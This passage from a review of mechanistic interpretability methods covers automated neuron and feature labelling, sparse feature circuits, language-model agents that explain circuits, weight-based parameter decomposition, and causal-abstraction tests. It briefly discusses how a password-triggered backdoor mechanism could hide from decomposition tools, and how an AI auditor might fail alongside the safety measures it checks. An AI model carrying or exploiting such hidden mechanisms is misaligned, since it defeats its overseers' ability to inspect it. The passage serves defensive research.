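GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that the technique worked worse on larger models. The poor results were partly due to many neurons being polysemantic, which makes learned features a more promising target.

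Later work made the scoring cheaper. In detection, the scoring model only has to identify which passages activate a feature, and in fuzzing it does the same for tokens within a passage. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that both methods cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in the scores to choices made in setting up the pipeline.

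Automated descriptions of what activates a neuron may also explain little about what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions by intervention and found that even the most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

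### Circuits made of features

Attention heads are polysemantic, so a circuit of heads is hard to read even when it is correct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits of sparse autoencoder features instead. They made each feature a node and included an error term for whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. They used gradients to estimate the effect of each node and edge on the output, and kept those with effects above a threshold. For better accuracy, they averaged the gradient at ten points between the normal and patched values.

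They tried this on subject–verb agreement, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". In Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, about 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. In Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, it took about 500 nodes, compared with about 50,000 neurons. But the circuits small enough to annotate, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, each explained only 21% of performance.

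The most persuasive result is a practical one from Marks and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set of biographies, the Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the profession only 62%. A person inspected the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Switching those off raised accuracy on profession to 88.5%. After some retraining on the same biased data, it reached 93.1%, level with a classifier trained on balanced data. The method failed with neurons because hardly any were interpretable enough to judge.

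Marks and colleagues also automated most of the process. They used the clustering method of Michaud and colleagues to find thousands of behaviours in ordinary text, then computed a circuit for each in Pythia-70M. One cluster contained numbered sequences and looked like a single skill, but its circuit combined general features for "what comes next" with narrower ones that detect a repeated pattern and copy from it. The bottom-up programme worked as intended here, though on a very small model. The thousands of circuits were unlabelled, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating them an open problem. Researchers later used attribution graphs to find circuits of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

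### Language models as researchers

Someone still has to look at a component, guess its role and design a test of that guess. Researchers have begun to give this job to agents, which are language models that can run code and act on the results.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* had Claude Opus 4.1 describe the components of six published circuits, the largest with 64 heads in a seven-billion-parameter model. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write its own prompts, and used these tools about 14 times per component. Many of its descriptions matched the published ones, but it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and a single attempt.

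Some of the agreement may have come from memory, because Claude could recite the indirect object circuit, including the head numbers, without running any experiments. To test whether it used the evidence, the researchers mixed scrambled data into its results. Performance fell sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the results, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. At least one published answer also looked doubtful, because a head that human researchers had labelled a previous-token head gave the previous token its highest attention in only 42% of cases on ordinary text.

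In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of memory by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known algorithms. Their system, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, tests the proposal by intervention, and tries again if the test fails. They also ran HyVE on ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model.

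| Model running HyVE | Right type of role | Right task | Fully correct in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |

There were only five types of role, and always choosing the most common one would have scored 44%. Gemini, which was the best at naming the task in the artificial models, got seven of the ten Llama components wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. An agent's record on circuits with known answers may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability on a real one.

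Testing was the weak point throughout. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but its code ran without error only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for Claude, whose tests were weaker. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Claude's accuracy on roles fell only from 79% to 73%, so a plausible first guess accounts for most of the score. They also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. It carried out a causal test on only 15 of them but still named the task as often as HyVE did.

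Coding errors will probably become rarer as models improve. Confident explanations that nobody has tested are a harder problem, because they look the same as good ones. The agents' task was also easier because they received circuits that someone had already located, which averaged two components in the artificial models.

### Do the units depend on the dictionary?

Automation can produce more labels, but it can't make the labelled features real. Barez and colleagues list several ways sparse autoencoders fail, three of which are relevant here.

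Feature splitting in a larger dictionary might turn an entry for cities into separate entries for French and Italian cities, with no sign of which level the network itself uses. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Training encourages it, as a small example shows. Let $u$ be the network's direction for "city" and $v$ its direction for "Paris", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation for Rome is $u$, and for Paris it is $u + v$. Many autoencoders pay a penalty during training equal to the sum of their feature activations. Two dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

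| Dictionary | Penalty on Rome | Penalty on Paris |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ | 1 | 2 |
| $u$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1.41 |

Training favours the sparser dictionary, in which the "city" feature does not activate on Paris. A labeller would see the feature activate on Rome, Berlin and Madrid and call it "cities". That label would look right on nearly every example, but anyone who relied on the feature to detect mentions of cities would miss Paris.

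Instability between training runs is a more serious problem, because even a perfectly labelled feature from one run may be missing from the other. Labelling the dictionaries from both runs would double the work without showing which features the network uses.

Circuit search has a similar weakness. Suppose a model needs only one of two heads, A or B, to produce the right answer. If ACDC tests A first, removing it changes nothing, so ACDC deletes it. B is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. Had it tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, but they have no head in common. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that real models contain such redundancy, and Conmy and colleagues found one case where the testing order changed ACDC's results.

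Listing every alternative circuit is infeasible, because 32,000 edges form about $10^{9633}$ possible circuits. Even checking that one circuit matches the model on every input can be infeasible. For example, a network can compute any logical formula of true-or-false inputs, giving 1 when the formula holds and 0 otherwise. A circuit that always gives 0 matches that network only if no combination of inputs makes the formula true, and no known method can decide this quickly for every formula. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$ combinations to try. In practice researchers check circuits on a sample of prompts, so a circuit that passes may still fail on an input outside the sample.

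Defenders of the approach have good answers to some of these objections. Trained networks need not resemble the worst cases in theory, and gradient estimates that take little compute recover much of what people found by hand. Redundancy varies from case to case. When Marks and colleagues removed just a few nodes from their agreement circuits, the model could no longer do the task, which would be surprising if it had a complete spare circuit. Splitting may do little harm if the pieces form one of Olah's families, because the family could survive even when the number of members changes. The classifier for professors and nurses improved even though its dictionary may not have been the only possible one.

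These answers are enough for someone who wants to change a behaviour and can measure the result, but they can't rule out a hidden mechanism, because a silent "city" feature or an overlooked second circuit could conceal one.

### Who would read the labels?

Even if all these problems were solved and a machine produced 34 million correct ten-word labels, one person would need about 11 working years to read them at 250 words a minute. A large team could read them all but would still not know how the features interact.

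A search engine over the labels would help people who already know what to look for. Anyone else needs a summary more useful than a list of topics, one that groups features into variables and describes what happens when a variable changes. For example, the summary "These 500,000 features encode a word and a language" can be tested by changing the language part, which should change the language of the output but not its meaning.

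Agents have so far been weaker at this kind of grouping than at describing single components. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Claude also sorted attention heads into groups by function. The researchers checked the groups by swapping weights between heads, reasoning that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 in five circuits. Claude's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random groups but worse than the experts' in every circuit. These circuits had at most 64 heads.

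Relying on an AI for the summary also raises the question of whether to trust it. Olah compares this to the four colour theorem, whose computer proof no person can follow. He worries more that an AI that audits other AIs may fail in the same cases as the safety measures it is meant to back up. He sees a possible middle way in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts.

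People would have to know which parts those are. Checking a random sample would show how often the summary is wrong on average. But if a dangerous mechanism used 100 of the 34 million features, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

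## The case for tools that split the weights into parts

Even perfect labels would only describe the entries of a dictionary whose size researchers chose. Those entries are patterns in activations, which are the results of the computation that the network's weights carry out. Some researchers therefore start from the weights and try to split them into separate mechanisms.

They are trying to build a structure-discovery tool, which must find the parts of any trained network when no one knows in advance what those parts are. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this from concept-based work, in which researchers propose a concept and look for what corresponds to it in the network. A search for honesty, for instance, won't find a mechanism that nobody thought of.

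The tool also has to show that the parts it finds are the network's own, which is difficult with learned dictionaries. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that a transcoder is a different kind of network from the layer it imitates. It can perform computations that the original layer could not, so it may reach the right output by another method. Parts that add up to the original weights avoid this problem, because any selection of them is another setting of the same network's weights. But a matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the tool still needs a criterion for choosing one.

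### A toy network with known parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed three criteria for choosing the parts. They should add up to the network's weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. The weights involved still form one direction in the space of possible weights. Removing that direction should change the output when the network uses the fact and leave it unchanged otherwise.

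Braun and colleagues tested the idea on small networks whose parts they already knew. One receives five numbers, most of them usually zero, squeezes them into two dimensions, and tries to restore the original five:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, $w_1$ to $w_5$, and training often arranges the columns like the corners of a regular pentagon.

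Suppose each column has length 1.203 and each entry of $b$ is −0.447. If only the first input is active, with strength 1, the two-dimensional vector in the middle is $w_1$. Its dot product is 1.447 with itself, 0.447 with each neighbouring column, and −1.171 with each of the other two. Adding $b$ and setting negative values to zero gives the correct output, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

The obvious parts of this network are five matrices, each with one column of $W$ and zeros everywhere else:

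$$Z^{(c)} = w_c\, e_c^\top$$

Here $e_c$ is the vector that picks out input $c$. The five matrices add up to $W$. When only the first input is active, $Z^{(1)}$ alone gives the right output, and the other four don't change it at any strength from 0 to 1. For example, $Z^{(2)}$ at strength $m$ adds $0.447m$ to the second output, which never exceeds the 0.447 that $b$ subtracts. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, could not find these five parts because it returns at most two for a matrix with two rows.

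Braun and colleagues developed attribution-based parameter decomposition to find the parts without specifying them in advance. The method starts from random parts and adjusts them by training. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output, which is called the part's attribution. It then runs the network on only the most influential parts and trains them to reproduce the original output. Two further penalties push the parts to add up to the original weights and keep each one simple.

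| Toy network | Cosine similarity to true columns | Length relative to true columns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

A cosine similarity of 0.998 means the recovered column is only about 4 degrees from the true one. The recovered columns were 7–11% too short, perhaps because the penalties for accuracy and simplicity conflict. Training on the smaller network was also very brittle and worked only with a special adjustment.

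A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to help with several. The method found a part for each function, although some parts also contributed slightly to another function. In a version with the 50 neurons spread over two layers, the method found parts that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

### Small parts and random scaling

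In this first version, every part is as large as the whole network, so a thousand parts take a thousand times the memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced them with much smaller ones. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, each the product of two vectors:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top$$

The vector $v_c$ is the direction that the part reads from the incoming activation, and $u_c$ is the direction it writes to the output. The columns in the toy network had this form. A full 768-by-768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, while a rank-one part needs only 1,536. A matrix can also have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

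A separate network examines the activations and gives each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. If the importance is 1, the part must stay at full strength. If it is 0, the part should be free to take any strength without affecting the final output. To check this, the method multiplies each part by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 0.6 therefore gets a strength between 0.6 and 1. The method runs the network with the rescaled parts and compares its predictions with the original ones.

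It might seem enough to delete all the unimportant parts and check that the output stays the same. Suppose, though, that the network really has one mechanism, $P$, and a faulty decomposition contains three copies of it. The decomposition marks each copy as important on a third of the inputs and includes a remainder of $-2P$ so that everything still adds up to $P$. Deleting all but the important copy leaves $P$, so the faulty decomposition passes. With random scaling, the total strength is

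$$1 + r_1 + r_2 - 2r_3$$

times $P$. This averages 1 but is typically off by about 0.7, so the output changes and the decomposition fails. The same logic penalises a tool for splitting one general mechanism into many specialised ones, as feature dictionaries tend to do.

Random scaling can still miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a worst-case search to their 2026 version, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). The search adjusts the values of $r_c$ to make the predictions as wrong as possible. In the example, it would switch on both spare copies and remove the remainder, making the mechanism three times too strong.

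An unlimited search would reject good decompositions too. If 100 unused mechanisms each add 0.01 or −0.01 of noise to an output, they mostly cancel, leaving noise of around 0.1. A search that keeps the roughly 50 positive ones and deletes the negative ones raises the noise to about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues try to stop the search from exploiting such noise in single inputs, and in their evaluation the search has to use the same scaling for a whole batch of texts. They don't know how strict the test should be.

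### What the training penalises

VPD trains the parts and the importance network together to minimise a sum of five penalties.

| Penalty on | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Changes in the predictions under random scaling | Training can stall early or neglect typical cases |
| Changes in the predictions under the worst scaling found | Parts can interfere in ways that random scaling misses |
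| The total importance of all parts at each token | The tool could mark every part as important |
| Parts that are important on many tokens | One part could combine unrelated mechanisms |
| The difference between the weights and the sum of the parts | The parts need not add up to the network |

The penalty for frequent use is new in VPD. If $s_c$ is the total importance of a part over a batch of tokens, this penalty is proportional to

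$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$$

when importances are all 0 or 1. Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 tokens, one part does two unrelated jobs and is important on 500. It contributes about 4,480 to the sum. Two parts that do one job each, on 250 tokens each, contribute about 3,990. The penalty on total importance is the same either way, so only the frequency penalty gives the tool a reason to separate the two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for simplicity, since nobody has a good general measure of how simple a computation is.

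### A whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, a little over half the size of GPT-2 small. It is the largest language model so far to be almost entirely split up by parameter decomposition. They decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers, but not the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but only about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one token.

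| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. By this measure, a model that runs only on the parts VPD marks as important is about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. The figure was similar, at 10%, when OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million features replaced one layer of GPT-4's activations, though the two models are so different that the comparison is only rough.

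Many of the parts have a clear role. In the second layer, one pair of parts makes tokens attend to the tokens just before them, and removing one of the two reduces attention to recent tokens. Earlier studies attributed this behaviour to single "previous token heads", but the pair is spread over several heads. VPD can find it because it doesn't treat the head as a unit.

The parts also allow causal tests. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP parts lowers this to 0.046, and the model predicts other closing symbols instead. The researchers then searched for a small set of parts that could produce the bracket with everything else deleted, and found one with 14 parts. This set failed completely when a search for the worst case could switch other parts back on. For the same prediction one word earlier in the text, a set chosen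 with worst-case scaling had 162 parts, so a short explanation may leave out most of the mechanism.

In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote the output direction of a single part to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They also chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated parts, and they call the example cherry-picked.

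### Evidence that the parts are the network's own

Changing a replacement's input can test whether it has copied a layer's real computation. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for all four MLP layers, giving each one clean input from the original model. On that input, the best of these raised the loss by only 0.18. When each transcoder instead received input that included the errors of the earlier ones, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's parts raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. The transcoders did better on clean input, but the parts seem closer to what the layers actually do.

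The number of parts VPD uses is also stable. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount, and each run used 6,500–7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000). Transcoders used nearly all their entries, however many they had.

The parts themselves are much less consistent across runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each part with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the reading directions, 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.28 for whole parts. This agreement is weak, but stronger than for untrained parts, which score 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. Transcoders trained in the usual way did better, at 0.61 or 0.81 depending on the type.

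Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, with no single correct one. Sparse autoencoders are unstable in a similar way, and decomposing weights instead of activations has not removed the problem.

VPD's parts are also not fully independent of one another. The divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search for harmful scalings, and 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts evidently wreck the output, though it is hard to say how often anyone would choose one by accident.

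### Cost, settings and data

VPD needs a lot of computation for such a small model. The run processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, and each step involved several passes through the network. The importance network is also large. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model has.

The method also needs careful tuning. If the penalty on total importance is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly, and if it is too low, too many parts are important at once. Bushnaq and colleagues say that this penalty and two learning rates usually need the most adjustment for each new model. On a toy network, a researcher can tune these settings until the known parts appear, but nobody knows the correct parts of a frontier model in advance.

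Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on larger models, one matrix at a time. To judge each part, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four on which that part was active and one on which a different part was active. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, VPD scored 0.20, the same as guessing, so its parts had no recognisable theme. The result may reflect tuning as much as the method, but it is a reason not to assume that success with four layers will carry over to a deeper model.

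Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.62 on the same matrix. It checks whether the parts reproduce the output of the matrix they came from, rather than the model's final output. It also ties each part to a feature in the residual stream, which switches the part on and gives it a meaning. They applied the method to one matrix in the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-8B. They left out the requirement that inactive parts be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects on their results. Leaving it out makes the method easier to scale but gives up the strongest available check that the parts are the network's own. The method also brings back a feature dictionary whose size the researchers choose.

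All these methods depend on the texts used to run them, and this dependence may matter most for safety. Suppose a model has a harmful mechanism triggered by a secret password that never appears in the data. The weights for that mechanism must be somewhere in the sum of the parts. But because the mechanism is never important on any of the texts, VPD's training does not reward separating it from the rest. It could share a part with something harmless or lie among the 29,000 unused parts. A researcher could add texts that might trigger the mechanism, but would have to guess what to look for.

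### From small parts to large ones

A structure-discovery tool saves little labour if it returns as many pieces as a feature dictionary. VPD found about 10,000 parts in a model with 12,288 MLP neurons, roughly one part for every 2,800 weights in the matrices it decomposed. At the same rate, a model with 70 billion parameters would have about 25 million parts, not far below the 34 million entries in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Nobody knows whether the rate would hold. Bushnaq and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write short labels for 10,000 parts, so labelling can be automated here too, but the labels don't group the parts.

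An older method, graph clustering, goes straight for large groups. It treats each neuron as a point and each weight as a link whose strength is the weight's absolute size. An algorithm then divides the points into groups $S_1, \dots, S_k$, keeping strong links inside groups where it can. A common aim is to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{strength of links leaving } S_i}{\text{total link strength of neurons in } S_i}$$

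Grouping neurons by the weights between them takes little compute and needs no data. But it puts every neuron in exactly one group, which doesn't suit neurons that serve several functions. In the toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, it could return at most 50 groups. It also measures a link by the size of its weight, and a large weight may have little effect if its input is rarely active. Parameter decomposition can divide a single neuron's weights among many parts and measures each part by its effect on the output, but it then has to assemble those parts into something larger.

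Bushnaq and colleagues assemble them by looking for parts that are important at the same time. They assign each possible grouping a cost:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of parts in it. The term $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits needed to say which group is in use, and $\alpha r_i$ is the length of the description of the group's contents. Merging two parts means naming one group instead of two when both are in use, but describing both parts even when only one is needed.

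For two equally common parts, merging lowers the cost if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where $q$ is the fraction of one part's tokens on which the other is important too. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 10$, the two parts merge if they overlap on more than about 60% of their tokens. A higher $\alpha$ requires more overlap and gives smaller groups. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, so the size of their groups depends partly on a setting that nobody has justified.

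So far the results are modest. One group contains three parts from two layers, all related to opening angle brackets, and another has four parts that respond to several kinds of opening symbol. The method compares importance only at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms that work across positions. An induction head, for example, may use one part at an earlier token and another at the current one, and the two might never be important at the same token. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests an alternative in which each part spans all the layers from the start.

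Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used their groups, because single parts were already fairly easy to interpret. Researchers can study a model with 10,000 parts without larger units, but they would need them for a model with 25 million. Even groups of three or four would leave millions of pieces to understand.

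## The case for tools that find high-level variables

We can shorten the account of a network by grouping its small parts, or by finding the few quantities its computation depends on, whichever parts carry them. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference with a cash register. You can say that the register adds numbers, that it adds them column by column and carries, or that particular electronic parts do the adding. The second description is short, and it would still be correct if the manufacturer replaced the electronics with gears. Similarly, a network with 25 million parts might add three numbers in two steps.

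Short descriptions are also easy to get wrong, so most research has focused on testing them. Finding them is harder, and fewer methods attempt it.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

The main framework for these tests is causal abstraction, in which a researcher changes variables in a proposed algorithm and makes the matching changes inside the network. The algorithm is a faithful high-level model of the network if the effects of the changes in the algorithm predict the effects in the network.

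Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. It might first compute $S = x + y$ and then $S + z$, or it might first compute $T = y + z$ and then $x + T$. Both methods give the right answer on every input, so we can't tell them apart from the outputs alone.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 7. In the first algorithm, $S$ is the sum of the first two numbers, so replacing its base value, 3, with its source value, 9, changes the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. In the rival algorithm, $T$ is the sum of the last two numbers, and the same replacement gives 1 + 12 = 13. Activation patching makes the matching swap in the network, on the activations that supposedly hold $S$. If the network then answers 12, the result supports the first proposal.

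Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps where the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

If the network gives the predicted answer in 930 of 1,000 swaps, the score is 93%. The full definition requires a perfect match. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network $\mathcal{L}$ into states of the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. For every input $x$ and every permitted change $I \leftarrow i$ to the network's internal values,

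$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

In words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

### Learning where a variable sits

The test assumes that someone knows which activations hold $S$. Suppose the adding network has two hidden neurons with these values:

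$$h_1 = 0.8S - 0.6z, \qquad h_2 = 0.6S + 0.8z$$

Its output is $0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$, which equals $S + z$. On the base input, $h_1$ is 0.6 and $h_2$ is 4.2. On the source input, they are 3 and 11. Replacing only $h_1$ with its source value gives an output of 6.48, and replacing only $h_2$ gives 15.52. Neither is 12, so a researcher who swapped one neuron at a time would reject a correct algorithm.

The variable lies along a direction that uses both neurons. Rotating the two coordinates recovers $S = 0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$ and $z = -0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$. Replacing $S$ with 9, leaving $z$ at 3 and rotating back changes the neurons to 5.4 and 7.8. The output is then exactly 12.

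Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it to replace a brute-force search over sets of neurons. With $R$ for the rotation, each swap is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(R\,h_{\text{source}})_{S},\ (R\,h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big]$$

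The coordinates assigned to $S$ come from the source, and all the others come from the base. Those other coordinates hold the remaining variables and activity that, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), makes no difference to the task. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the outputs after swapping match the algorithm's as closely as possible. Researchers originally had to try different numbers of coordinates for each variable, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of the search that learns this number too.

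Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives four objects and answers yes if the first two match each other and so do the last two, or if neither pair matches. They proposed an algorithm with two intermediate variables, one for each pair, and found a rotation with 100% accuracy.

They also reached 100% on a language task in which a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The proposed variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the coordinates for this variable turned out to split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network had stored both words but had not yet computed the relation between them. A variable can therefore get a perfect score even when the network has not computed what the variable's name describes.

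### When the map does the computing

A rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions. Some representations may not, which is a reason to allow curved maps too. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, so a match is no longer evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

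Their most important condition is that each layer gives a different activation to every input, so the activation identifies the input. An unrestricted map can then, in effect, run the algorithm itself. It can recover the base and source inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and pick an activation that makes the network give that answer.

The adding network shows why the condition matters. Its hidden layer can't distinguish the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, because it holds only the total of the first two numbers. No map, however flexible, could recover $y + z$ from that total, so the rival algorithm fails. But Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost certainly keep all inputs distinct when training begins, so a language model loses no information that would rule out the rival.

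The experiments also included networks that can't do the indirect object task. The algorithm they tested had one variable, the order in which the two names occur. Curved maps scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights. These maps also succeeded on the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map scored nearly perfectly at every stage.

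One reply is to look at how complicated a map has to be. As training went on, simpler maps were enough, and the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. That suggests linear maps are picking up something real. But Sutter and colleagues, who share this intuition, say they can't justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

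A stronger reply is to test the map on new material. When the training and test sentences used different names, the curved maps failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their answer on this kind of test. They accept the theorem, and even that a network "implements" the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such claim explains anything. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation. They point to research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle a changed version of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

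This reply seems right, so an accuracy score on the kind of inputs used to train the map is weak evidence without a test on different inputs and a comparison with an untrained network.

### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that even the natural compromise, allowing only linear maps, isn't safe. Its example is a false grammar rule, that feminine subjects take plural verbs. No competent model follows this rule, so no map should make it look as if one does.

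A model may well have one direction $g$ for the subject's gender and another direction $n$ that controls whether the next verb is plural. Let "man" have the activation $g = -1$, $n = -1$ and "woman" the activation $g = 1$, $n = -1$. The verb is plural if $n$ is above zero, and the model never uses $g$ to choose it. Now describe the same activations with the coordinates $u = g$ and $v = n - g$. For "man", $v$ is 0. Replace its $u$ with the value from "woman", which is 1, and convert back:

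$$g = u = 1, \qquad n = v + u = 1$$

The verb becomes plural, so gender appears to control number, but the connection comes only from the choice of coordinates. Pure rotations are less likely to create this false connection. In this example, no rotation can push $n$ above 0, the boundary between singular and plural, but rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

The researchers produced the effect in Pythia-1b with maps that add a small amount of stretching to a rotation. Their more worrying case involves a variable that people had taken seriously. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might keep track of whether to carry a one. If it does, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers could not align the variable using a rotation, but the slightly freer maps worked well, and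 that result could easily have passed for a discovery.

Two checks suggested otherwise. First, the direction that separated the inputs for the carry variable was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answers. For a genuine feature, such as the agreement between a subject and its verb, singular prompts lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts lie in the region that produces plural ones. Second, deleting the two dimensions the map had found lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. If the model relied on those dimensions to carry, accuracy should have fallen far more, unless other components made up for the loss.

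Alignment search is still useful, but it works best as one test among several, and somebody has to propose an algorithm before the search can look for it in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where". The candidate algorithms are obvious for adding three numbers, but nobody knows what to propose first for a task like writing a legal brief.

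### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid the proposal by asking only whether two models use the same algorithm, without identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which shouldn't affect the algorithm, and compare the variants' activations. If a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model's variants, the pair gets a high score, up to a maximum of 1.

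They calibrated the score on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Each transformer used one of six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On the indirect object task, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

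A high score could save a lot of work, because an explanation of a model with 160 million parameters might then also cover one with 2.8 billion. But someone has to explain the small model first, and the method needs a known circuit to produce the variants.

### Predicting the shape of activations from the data

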